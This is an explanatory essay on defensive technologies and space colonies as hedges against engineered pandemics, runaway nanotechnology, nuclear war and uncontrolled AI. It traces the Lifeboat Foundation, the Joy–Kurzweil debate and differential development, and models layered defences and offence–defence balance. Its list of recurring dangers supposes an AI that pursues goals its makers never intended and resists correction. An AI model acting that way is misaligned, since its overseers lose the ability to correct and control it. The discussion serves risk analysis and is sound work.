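# Defensive technology and space colonies as protection against technological catastrophe

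## The strategy, its origin and the risks it answers

People have proposed defensive technologies and space colonies as protection against disasters that humans cause, such as the release of an engineered virus or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The proposal assumes that nobody can usually stop a dangerous technology, because too many people in too many places have reasons to pursue it. If that is right, the best course is to develop defences faster than the dangers, and to keep colonies in reserve in case the defences fail. The Lifeboat Foundation, a small American charity, adopted this as its programme in the 2000s. According to its *FAQ*, slowing dangerous technologies is "usually not feasible", so the foundation will do all it can to speed up defences against every possible threat.

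Parts of the strategy have since reappeared under other names. Some researchers call the first half "differential technological development". Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls a version of it "d/acc". The second half now appears in plans for cities on the Moon and Mars.

### Catastrophes, hedges and defences

An existential catastrophe kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *Existential risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which described threats that could cause extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who could recover. The difference matters when deciding which protections to fund. A stock of vaccines is useful in an ordinary epidemic, a global catastrophe and perhaps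 an existential one. A colony on Mars does nothing for people dying on Earth, and most of its value as insurance comes from the case where nobody on Earth is left to rebuild.

A hedge limits the loss if a disaster happens, whether or not it makes the disaster less likely. A defensive technology makes attacks or accidents less harmful and adds little to anyone's ability to cause them. A respirator clearly qualifies, but a laboratory method that helps design both vaccines and viruses is a much more doubtful case. A self-sustaining colony could survive and grow indefinitely if all supplies from Earth stopped, which no space station so far could do.

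Four dangers recur in this literature. Someone could engineer a pathogen that spreads easily and kills most of its victims, and release it, deliberately or accidentally, before anyone had a vaccine. Machines that build copies of themselves from living matter could multiply until they had consumed the biosphere. An AI system more capable than its makers could pursue goals they never intended and resist correction, or give a small group the means to dominate or destroy everyone else. A large nuclear war could put enough soot from burning cities into the upper atmosphere to reduce sunlight for years, and the resulting famine could kill far more people than the explosions.

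### From Drexler's warning to Joy and Kurzweil

The fear of self-replicating machines goes back to *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler promoted molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by machines that place molecules with atomic precision. Drexler also warned of artificial "plants" whose leaves, no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, would crowd out real plants with foliage that nothing could eat, and of tough artificial "bacteria" that would drift like pollen and could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas quotes this warning in a text on the website of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that educates the public about the field. The scenario became popularly known as grey goo, but Freitas prefers "global ecophagy".

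Drexler later withdrew part of his warning. According to the press notice *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he conceded in a June 2004 paper that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, though runaway replicators would still break no law of physics. By then, his 1986 scenario had started a public argument.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, started the debate in April 2000 with an article in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Congressional staff summarised the article in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing. Joy held that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were converging and could produce intelligent, self-reproducing robots too small to see. The staff added that many experts thought this better suited to science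 fiction. Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which means deliberately not developing, or not publishing, a dangerous technology. He called it "the only realistic alternative I see", according to a news report on the website of IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy. He drew on the history of the atomic bomb, which physicists in the Second World War had not found a way to stop developing and which led to an arms race. Joy felt responsible for the work that he might yet do himself.

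The inventor Ray Kurzweil became Joy's chief opponent. That October Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of a halt. In November 2001, on a panel at Washington National Cathedral with Joy and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, he proposed a national programme of defence against genetic, nanotechnological and robotic dangers. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health would run it, with a budget equal to the two agencies' own, according to KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil proposes national defense program for genetic, nanotechnology and robotics technologies* (2001), a report from his own news site. McKibben had suggested considering a complete ban on developing technology. Kurzweil answered that only a totalitarian government could enforce a ban,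 and that it would mean losing cures that would save tens of millions of lives.

Kurzweil made the argument to the US House Committee on Science in April 2003. He said that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts at once, so nobody could give it up as if it were a single project. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, reducing its benefits and increasing its dangers. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defence can keep up. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. An unregulated industry with no licensing of practitioners responded by developing an "immune system" of protective software, and viruses remained only a nuisance.

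Kurzweil's case depends heavily on this analogy, which is weaker than he made it sound. Programmers can send a software patch to millions of machines in hours, and the owner of a ruined computer can restore it from a backup. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected, and people who die before they receive it cannot be restored. Kurzweil himself supplied the best counter-argument. He thought engineered organisms a more immediate danger than nanotechnology, and reminded the committee that a bioterrorist does not have to put his "innovations" through the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. He meant this as a reason to hurry with antiviral drugs, but it is equally a reason to expect the defence to come after the threat.

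Joy and Kurzweil agreed more than their exchange suggests, since both took the dangers seriously. They disagreed about whether anyone can slow a technology down in practice, and there are historical examples to support each side.

### Bostrom and Frist

Bostrom's 2002 paper moved the discussion from particular inventions to a class of outcomes. *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom's announcement of it on the Foresight Institute's website, argued that humanity has a substantial probability of falling victim to an existential risk, and that these risks share features which make ordinary risk management unworkable. Societies normally manage risk by learning from accidents, which is impossible after an extinction. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) added that, on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous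 expected value. This argument now does more than any other to attract money to the subject, but it doesn't establish how much any given project would reduce the risk, which funders need to know.

William Frist, a physician and then majority leader of the US Senate, advocated the defensive half of the strategy in a lecture on Nantucket on 3 August 2005. He called for a new Manhattan Project, named after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to combat infectious disease and biological weapons. In *Frist Calls For Manhattan Project For The 21st Century*, Frist (2005) said that a vaccine against avian influenza would arrive, at best, six to nine months after a pandemic began, and in small quantities, and that the country had enough of the antiviral drug Tamiflu for no more than one percent of its people. He also warned that a few moderately skilled technicians could mount a serious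 biological attack with a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment, and that no intelligence agency could promise to prevent it.

Frist wanted the ability to detect and identify any new infection, natural or otherwise, engineer a vaccine and a cure, and manufacture and deliver them in time. That meant more money for basic research, medical training and public health, stores of drugs and vaccines, and networks to distribute them. He named no budget but said no price was too high when the life of the nation might be at risk.

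Frist compared a death rate of 3 percent in the influenza of 1918–19 with 50 percent for the avian strain H5N1, but the two figures seem to measure different things. By his own account, the earlier pandemic infected 500 million people and killed 50 million, or 10 percent of those infected. The 3 percent looks like a share of everyone alive at the time, while the 50 percent is a share of people with confirmed infections, a group that tends to leave out mild cases. H5N1 was still frightening, but the gap between the two diseases was smaller than his audience would have understood.

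### The Lifeboat Foundation's programme

Eric Klien, who had made money from shares and online dating, founded the Lifeboat Foundation in Nevada in 2002. Patrick Salsbury, a senior associate of the Foresight Institute who liked the idea of moving into space, complained that the foundation's early website called grey goo inevitable, "and with that being the case, so is the end of life itself". The later, calmer FAQ concedes that engineers could rather easily design manufacturing systems that would not run amok, and says the greater danger is someone building a destructive replicator on purpose.

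In its mission statement, the Lifeboat Foundation says it would help speed up the development of new methods against viruses, including new kinds of vaccine and RNA interference (a process by which cells destroy chosen genetic messages). It would also support "effective nanotechnological defensive strategies", and self-sustaining space colonies in case the other defences failed. In August 2006 it launched four programmes, BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats, and announced eleven more, including one against antimatter. According to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006), Philippe Van Nedervelde, the foundation's "chief evangelist", said that governments and corporations think only in the short term. In *Save Humanity*, a presentation abstract, the foundation also described its plan for sealed bunkers on Earth and spacecraft that could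 evacuate as many people as possible in an emergency.

BioShield, the expensive part, was a 100-billion-dollar programme to speed up technologies against viruses. The Lifeboat Foundation lists Frist, Joy and Kurzweil as its backers, although Joy and Kurzweil had been opponents in 2000. But Frist mentioned neither that sum nor the foundation in his Nantucket lecture.

The foundation did accept some relinquishment. It objected when the US government published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus online, and supported Kurzweil's proposal that Congress forbid government websites to publish sensitive data on virulent genomes. It also backed Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme that helped former Soviet states give up weapons. These measures covered only particular weapons and pieces of information, so they were much narrower than Joy's proposal to limit whole fields of research.

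The foundation forecast that molecular manufacturing might become possible by 2020 "or perhaps even sooner", and could start an arms race that threatened everyone's survival. It estimated that an attack using the technology would cost about as much as the anthrax letters of 2001, which it believed were the work of one person. Robotics, in which it included AI, could become dangerous as early as 2035. At the end of 2026, nobody has built a molecular manufacturing system of the kind Drexler described, while uncontrolled AI became a serious concern well before 2035. Anyone who had divided money among the threats according to this timetable would have wrongly favoured molecular manufacturing over AI.

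### What became of the money

By 2011 the foundation had raised a little over $500,000 and spent most of it supporting conferences and publishing papers. Ashlee Vance, who profiled it that year for *Bloomberg Businessweek*, found it "unclear how far along any of these projects is". Sonia Arrison, a member of its advisory board, had told Vance the year before that it was basically a website that raises money for various things.

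The foundation began accepting bitcoin in 2013 and set up what it called the world's first bitcoin endowment. *What happened to the Lifeboat Foundation’s Bitcoin Endowment Fund?* (2021), by the cryptocurrency news site Protos, examined the foundation's published addresses. They had received about 1,173 bitcoins, worth some 1.9 million dollars when they came in, and held 31, although the foundation's website listed 547. Protos could identify only two uses of the fund, buying cryptocurrency mining equipment and trading to diversify its holdings. Coins that left the addresses were not necessarily spent. A later Protos article, *Lifeboat Foundation’s donations are a blast from crypto past*, found that coins often moved to other addresses belonging to the foundation, which Protos believed still had significant holdings.

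The US tax authority revoked the Lifeboat Foundation's charitable tax exemption in 2020, after three years without the required filings. The foundation seems to have regained its status, since Gudsy's charity directory page *Lifeboat Foundation* now shows an exemption with a ruling date of August 2024. Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go* reported no public proof of any development of the shields or habitats.

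In its account of 2025, the Lifeboat Foundation reports a new edition of an anthology of essays and science fiction, a rebuilt website, a blog with nearly 150,000 posts and talks by its advisers at many conferences. It has helped pay for projects including classroom experiments on a high-altitude glider and a children's book about a moon base. Its fundraising goal was 25,000 dollars, compared with BioShield's price of 100 billion dollars. The foundation still says on its programme list that it has begun to design a self-sustaining habitat called Ark I.

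The foundation never tested its strategy, so its record is poor evidence against it. A charity of its size could not have developed an antiviral drug, let alone built a space colony. The record does show how easily people can mistake a list of named shields for a programme of work, and they could make the same mistake when a better-funded organisation presents such a list.

### The questions for a funder

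The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a more serious objection with Klien in October 2005, when he declined a seat on the scientific advisory board. In *Missing the boat*, Aaronson (2005) wrote that he thought the risk of grey goo was small, and that climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation were more pressing. His main objection was that nobody can say with confidence which measures would help against such unlikely events, and that some might raise the risk. His joking example was a space ark that alerts hostile aliens. In the comments, he also expressed doubt because Biosphere 2, the sealed habitat in Arizona, had failed, and nobody had shown much interest in a permanent settlement in Antarctica, which would be far easier than one in space.

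Aaronson's objection applies unevenly. Doctors can test a vaccine in a trial and engineers can test an air filter in a room, whereas nobody can rehearse the end of the world to see whether a colony survives it. Someone deciding whether to fund these hedges, or to count on them, therefore has to take them one at a time:

- How much risk would a given defence or colony remove, and how could anyone estimate it?
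- Can a society choose which technologies come first, and can it tell a defence from a weapon beforehand?
- Could a vaccine reach people before a new pathogen had spread, and could RNA interference do the job faster?
- How much protection is available before anyone has identified the pathogen?
- Would defences against self-replicating machines work, and are those machines a danger worth paying to prevent?
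- What would protect people from AI that someone misuses or nobody controls?
- What would a colony need in order to live without Earth, and which catastrophes would it outlive?
- Would the same money buy more safety in a refuge on Earth, or in preventing the disaster?

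## How to estimate the risk a defence or a colony removes

Before a disaster can end the human species, it has to start, grow to a global scale, and then either kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, match a layer of defence to each stage: prevention, response and resilience. They write the probability that a particular danger causes extinction in a given period, such as this century, as a product:

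p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Laboratory safety rules and relinquishment act on c. Vaccines and respirators act mainly on g, because they slow or stop an outbreak that has already begun. Refuges and colonies act on e, because they may leave someone alive to rebuild. Some measures affect more than one factor. Respirators that keep power and water workers at their posts could lower e as well as g. Vaccines could also lower c, because an attacker might not bother to release a virus against a population that can quickly vaccinate itself.

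Suppose that for some engineered virus c is 20 percent, g is 10 percent and e is 5 percent. Then p is 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000, and halving any one of the three makes it 1 in 2,000. A vaccine programme that halves g therefore lowers p as much as a colony that halves e. Percentage points are a poor guide because taking five points off c lowers the risk by a quarter, while taking five off g halves it and taking five off e removes it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor people can halve the most times.

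A factor close to 100 percent is usually hard to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit, almost nothing can keep the damage from becoming global, so the paper recommends spending on deflecting asteroids and securing food, and nothing on containing the damage. Where all three layers of defence have a fair chance of working, it recommends spreading the money across them, because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out. That advice assumes a large budget, and a small funder may do better to put everything into the factor it can halve most cheaply.

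The product covers only extinction. It leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. It also leaves out the lives saved in lesser disasters, so a funder who looks only at p will undervalue vaccines compared with colonies.

### Defences that fail together

The formula holds even when the layers affect one another, because g and e are conditional probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the layer before it has failed. Multiplying how often vaccines fail in general by how often refuges fail in general works only if the failures are independent, so that one doesn't make the next more likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider interactions between layers.

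Take three layers that each fail 10 percent of the time. If they are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of threats get through all three. Now add a 5 percent chance of a common-cause failure, a single event or weakness that disables all three at once. Threats get through in that 5 percent of cases and in 0.1 percent of the other 95 percent, which makes about 5.1 percent altogether. The risk is 51 times as high, although no layer has become worse at its own job. After that, ordinary improvements hardly help:

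| Version of the example | Threats that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, no common cause | 0.1% |
| The same layers with a 5% common cause | 5.1% |
| As above, with one layer's own failure rate halved | 5.05% |
| As above, with a fourth 10% layer that the common cause also disables, instead of the halving | 5.01% |
| Three layers, with the common cause halved to 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Four 10% layers, with a 5% common cause that cannot reach the fourth | 0.5% |

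The last row is the best argument for a refuge or a colony. An extra layer that is no more reliable than the others, but is out of reach of whatever disables them, cuts the risk tenfold. A colony that needs spare parts from Earth would fail along with its suppliers, so adding it would barely change the total risk.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. Each layer in the example fails 14.5 percent of the time, including failures from the common cause. Multiplying the three measured rates would give a combined failure rate of 0.3 percent, about a seventeenth of the true figure.

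Real defences share many weaknesses. Vaccine plants, mask factories and refuges may depend on the same few suppliers, or run on software from one company whose faulty update could stop them all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that growing specialisation and global interdependence may weaken resilience. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions would withstand nuclear war, eruptions, cyberattacks, pandemics and other disasters, found no place on Earth resilient against all of them. Australia did well against the widest range, but it would still depend on trade and international cooperation continuing.

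An adversary is a more dangerous common cause than an accident, because someone who wants to leave no survivors can learn the survival plans and attack those too. War or political collapse can end cooperation on prevention and response at once. One disaster can also remove the protection against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on an airport runway. Flights had been diverted to that airport after a terrorist attack at another, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing planes off the take-off route.

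### Risk that builds up and risk from a transition

The three factors don't account for timing, which matters when someone proposes to speed up a technology. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, from step or transition risk, which comes from moving from one condition to another. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks, because every extra year adds some danger. Creating the first AI far more capable than humans would be a transition. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expects the risk to jump at that point and then stop accumulating, because either the catastrophe has happened or a well-behaved AI can prevent later ones.

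A state risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 9.5 percent over a century but only 4.9 percent over fifty years, so leaving the dangerous state early reduces the total risk. A transition with a 5 percent chance of disaster carries the same risk in 2080 as in 2030, unless people use the delay to prepare. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *state vs step risk* therefore finds no general presumption for or against postponing a transition.

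Most real decisions involve both risks. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on making such systems safe would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percent of risk a year, so if they were the only other danger, delay would be well worth it. Delay would stop being worthwhile if other sources, such as engineered viruses, added more than about 1 percent of risk for each year without the AI's help. These inputs are rough guesses from four years ago, but anyone who wants to slow or hasten a transition has to make this comparison.

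The benefit of delay depends on how productive the preparation is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the last stage of development before AI surpasses top human experts at almost everything. Its scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example puts the chance of losing control at 75 percent if development runs at full speed. For a regulator to hold the monthly danger to about 1 percent while delaying completion by no more than a year, safety research would have to be at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured its productivity. If the research achieves nothing, slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged.

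### Whether faster growth lowers the total

Economists have asked the same question about technology as a whole. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity could be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would then raise the risk at first but improve the chance of long-run survival. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that consumption drives the risk in this model, while in reality technology probably drives the most worrying risks.

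In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model risks that technology itself creates. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is the sum, over all levels, of the yearly risk multiplied by the time spent at that level. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level, so it lowers the total as long as the total is finite. If technology never becomes safe enough to keep the total finite, catastrophe is certain, and temporarily speeding up progress doesn't change that. Stopping progress also makes catastrophe certain in this model, because even a small yearly risk, if it stays constant, eventually leads to one.

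That model gives no reason to expect the world to become safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner added a planner who divides output between consumption and safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose is worth more. The planner therefore lets risk rise at first and later spends enough on safety to reduce it, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

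This result depends mainly on two assumptions. Spending on safety must be able to reduce risk faster than new technology adds it, and each doubling of consumption must add less to wellbeing than the doubling before it. If the second assumption fails, the yearly risk never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the long run even under the planner's best policy.

In one illustration, the risk today is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Instantly advancing all the world's technology by ten years raises that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of danger. Since even this impossibly large intervention produces only a small gain, a funder has little reason to support general economic growth as a hedge.

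The result also requires every technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the protections improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technologies accelerate. Survival is possible if the danger grows slowly enough for the protections to stay ahead of it. If it grows faster than a certain rate, the total risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well reduce the risk more than changing the pace of all research.

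Poor policy can also reverse the result. In a forum discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter pointed out that fear of a rival can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich a society becomes. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise note that a lack of coordination could prevent the expected fall in risk. I think this is the weakest point of the theory, since the dangers include arms races.

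Whether faster development raises total transition risk depends on how much it raises the yearly danger. Doubling the pace of development halves the time it takes. If the yearly danger also doubles, the total stays the same, and if it more than doubles, the total rises. A good planner can take more precautions when development is fast, so the total need not rise even where the yearly danger would otherwise more than double. If transitions were the only source of risk, a complete halt would be safest, but nuclear weapons already exist, so a halt would not remove all risk. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

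### Clancy's model of faster science

Growth also makes people healthier and richer, which a model that counts only catastrophes leaves out. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) weighs those benefits against the danger from biology. He compares the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. With the pause, later generations lose some income and some years of life, but the period when small groups can make viruses deadlier than any in nature starts a year later.

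During that period everyone faces an additional yearly chance of death. Clancy finds that faster science is still worthwhile if this added risk is below about 0.13 to 0.15 percent a year, depending on how he models health. The upper figure is roughly equivalent to losing half of humanity once every 320 years.

He estimates the actual danger using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people with good records on short-term predictions, and half were experts in the subjects concerned. They debated long-run risks and submitted forecasts. The superforecasters' forecasts imply an additional death rate of 0.0021 percent a year and the experts' imply 0.0385 percent, both well below the break-even point.

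The possibility of extinction can reverse this conclusion. Clancy derives a yearly extinction risk of 0.00016 percent from the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.02286 percent from the experts', about 140 times as high. At the experts' risk, a pause is better if the long-run future is worth more than about 95 to 470 years of the world's present wellbeing. At the superforecasters' risk, the threshold is about 19,000 to 91,000 years. Someone who expects humanity to last for millions of years would favour the pause on either forecast.

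Much also depends on what ends the dangerous period. In Clancy's main model, something outside ordinary science ends it, such as AI that transforms society, so faster science only makes the danger start sooner. If science itself produces the remedy, faster science brings forward both the start and the end of the period, and "racing to safety" makes sense again. Clancy also considers a programme that makes science both faster and better at reducing danger. To offset the danger starting a year earlier, the programme would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent. He estimates that a year of science typically cuts ordinary mortality risk by only about 0.26 percent.

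A narrow defence largely avoids this dilemma. Better respirators protect people without bringing engineered viruses any closer, which is Clancy's worry. A general advance in virology may protect people and also bring such viruses closer, so its value depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to cause a given harm compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it.

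### Limits of the estimates

Natural disasters have left a long record from which to estimate risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on past catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that puts the risk of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered viruses or advanced AI. The review *Extinction of the human species* finds far greater uncertainty about human-made threats and describes it as unclear how plausible nuclear war or pandemics are as causes of extinction.

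Expert forecasts don't provide a reliable estimate either. Clancy had only 14 biosecurity experts, and a tournament designed to make experts and superforecasters persuade each other still left them far apart. In a population of eight billion, a biological defence costing a billion dollars a year that halved the extinction risk would prevent about 900,000 expected deaths a year on the experts' figure, at roughly 1,100 dollars each, but only about 6,400 on the superforecasters' figure, at more than 150,000 dollars each. Neither estimate includes future generations or the lives saved in smaller epidemics.

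Tests can help estimate how well individual layers of defence work, but only against events much smaller than the catastrophe they are meant to stop. About 30 successes in a row show, with 95 percent confidence, that a defence fails less than 10 percent of the time. Showing that a set of defences fails together less than 0.1 percent of the time would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a joint failure, and nobody can run even one such trial. A vaccine network that performs well in an ordinary epidemic has not been tested against an intelligent attacker or a war that closes its factories.

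Two protections against the same danger can be compared without knowing p. If a respirator programme would halve g for an engineered pandemic and a refuge would lower e by a tenth, the programme removes five times as much extinction risk, whether p is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. To choose between them, it is therefore more useful to estimate how far each one lowers its own factor, and what could disable it along with the others, than to argue about p. A funder choosing between different dangers, or deciding whether to spend anything at all, still needs an estimate of p.

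## Choosing which technologies to speed up

Speeding up all technology at once does little for safety, even in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. A funder who wants to do more has to choose particular technologies to speed up. Bostrom proposed this in his 2002 paper as part of a strategy he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. The strategy doesn't require preventing any invention permanently. If engineered viruses and cheap air filters will both be developed, people are safer if the filters come first.

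Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies make a risky technology less likely to do harm, as sealed cabinets do in a virus laboratory. Defensive technologies limit the harm once it happens. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger. Governments have already promoted substitutes for decades by helping solar and wind power displace coal.

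Buterin brought the principle to a much larger audience in November 2023 with "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a manifesto with a similar title by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wanted to steer it. In "d/acc", the "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He sorted defences into four domains, shown here with examples from his follow-up essay, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*:

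| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | Solar panels and batteries, which make communities less dependent on central supplies |
| Biological | Sewage monitoring, air filtering, vaccines with openly published designs |
| Cyber | Mathematical proofs that software works as intended, secure hardware, "sandboxes" that confine a program |
| Information | Community Notes (fact-checks that users of a social network write and rate), prediction markets |

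Critics concerned with AI safety told Buterin that his plan might work over half a century, but that AI more capable than any human could be only about six years away. They argued that people must therefore also slow the dangerous technology down. In the 2025 essay, Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay and admitted that he had offered no specific strategy for slowing anything. He now supports legal liability for AI and, if that proves too weak, a means of temporarily cutting the world's AI computing power. He regards both as stopgaps that give people more time to build defences.

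A funder still has to decide which technologies belong in the table. The choice depends on whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers, whether people will be using it before the threat arrives, whether someone could use it for attack or oppression, and whether the market would supply it anyway.

### Helping defenders more than attackers

Many technologies are harder to judge than a respirator because both attackers and defenders can use them. A program that finds software flaws helps engineers fix them, but it also helps thieves break in. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens in such contests when both sides invest more.

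Their software model counts "zero-days", the flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, and that the attacker has the resources to find A of them and the defender D. If the two search independently, the defender will have missed a share (N − D)/N of whatever the attacker finds. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days is

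A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender has missed | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

If both sides increase their efforts to find flaws equally, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. When both make little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can exploit nearly all the flaws it finds. Once the defender has found almost all the flaws, the attacker has few left to exploit.

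Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. An attacker can walk round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective. France left gaps in the Maginot Line, its fortifications against Germany, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible that France would have defended itself notably better in 1940 if both it and Germany had had twice the resources.

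Extra effort helps at every stage if only the defender makes it. If the attacker finds 50 flaws and the defender finds 60 instead of 50, the number of zero-days falls from 25 to 20. The early stage that favours attackers mainly concerns people funding tools that both sides will get.

The later stretch arrives only if the defender can cover nearly all the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the conditions for this, though defence against swarms of drones may. Preparing a separate vaccine for each virus looks unpromising. Influenza A has a genome of about 14,000 letters, and Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, puts the number of variants that differ in just two letters at about 880 million. Only a small fraction of these would behave as distinct viruses, but that is still more than vaccine makers could prepare for. An air filter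 covers the airborne route for every variant, so a funder can expect to cover that gap at a calculable cost.

### Arriving, and being in use, before the threat

Sotos, a physician, also offers a rough way to estimate how soon a defence must be ready. Let E be the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The probability that civilisation survives y years is then

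(1 − P)^(E × y)

If E is 10,000 and P is one in ten million, the chance of disaster reaches 1 percent after about ten years and 50 percent after about 700 years. Sotos suggests comparing the time it takes to reach 1 percent with the time needed to develop a defence.

These dates are only illustrations, because nobody knows P and the model assumes that every attempt succeeds. The choice of E has some basis, since Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had each written at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques over eight years, though far fewer were engineering organisms.

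A defence reduces E, because fewer people can then cause a catastrophe, but Sotos gives several reasons why inventing one may not reduce E for long, or at all. Attackers can switch to a method that needs a different defence. If each new defence takes a year to develop and attackers always have another method available, the population is never fully protected. Leaders also have to make a correct decision quickly, so attackers can target the decision process itself.

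Deployment is the most practical of these problems. Unless people have already been vaccinated, responders have to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop a remedy, test it, manufacture perhaps billions of doses, distribute them and administer them, all before the disease takes hold. If each of these seven steps had a 90 percent chance of succeeding in time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only 48 percent of the time.

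The successful defence that Buterin imagines in a 2025 essay avoids most of this sequence. In his story, an outbreak in 2042 might have been five times worse than Covid-19, but buildings are already running filters and ventilation, and people carry air testers that need only a software update to recognise the new virus. The outbreak ends within two months, although only about 60 percent of people follow the basic advice on masks and staying home. The vaccine helps, but most of the protection was in place before the virus appeared. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how well filters work, but it suggests asking how many steps any proposed defence still requires after the alarm is raised.

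### Turning a defence to attack or oppression

Some defences protect people by watching them. Sewage monitoring can reveal a new virus, but also a neighbourhood's drug use. An extreme example is the "freedom tag", a device Bostrom imagined everyone wearing, which would send continuous video and sound to computers that look for signs of an attack. It might stop a lone terrorist, but it would give whoever controlled it extraordinary power over everyone else.

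Buterin prefers decentralised defences because central authorities are often a source of risk. He cites the World Health Organization's failure for years to acknowledge that Covid-19 spreads through the air, and the political backlash against compulsory vaccination. He also cites government-funded experiments that may have started the pandemic, but that is weaker evidence because the origin of the virus is still in dispute. More broadly, he argues that free societies have a better chance of lasting where defence is easy, because easy attack leaves people in fear of catastrophe and lets someone take permanent power by offering protection. He therefore wants tools that work even if the people or AIs in charge are not good.

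Decentralised defences are also less exposed to common-cause failure. Filters in a million buildings keep working if one ministry makes a bad decision, at least until they need replacing. But decentralisation has drawbacks that Buterin gives too little attention. If every clinic could make a vaccine from published instructions, more people would have biological equipment and the skill to use it, which might increase Sotos's E. Sotos also thinks that if individuals held the countermeasures and decided when to take them, governments would have to trust the public more than any government has so far. Filters in schools don't require that trust, but for medicines and laboratory tools, the argument for decentralisation has to be made case by case.

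### What the market would supply anyway

A grant reduces risk only to the extent that it changes what happens. Suppose a company would start selling a cheap breath tester in 2032, and a grant brings the date forward to 2030. The grant adds two years of protection, and the rest of the tester's benefit would have come anyway. If nobody could build the virus it guards against before 2035, those two years are worth little beyond practice in using the tester and any protection it gives against ordinary influenza.

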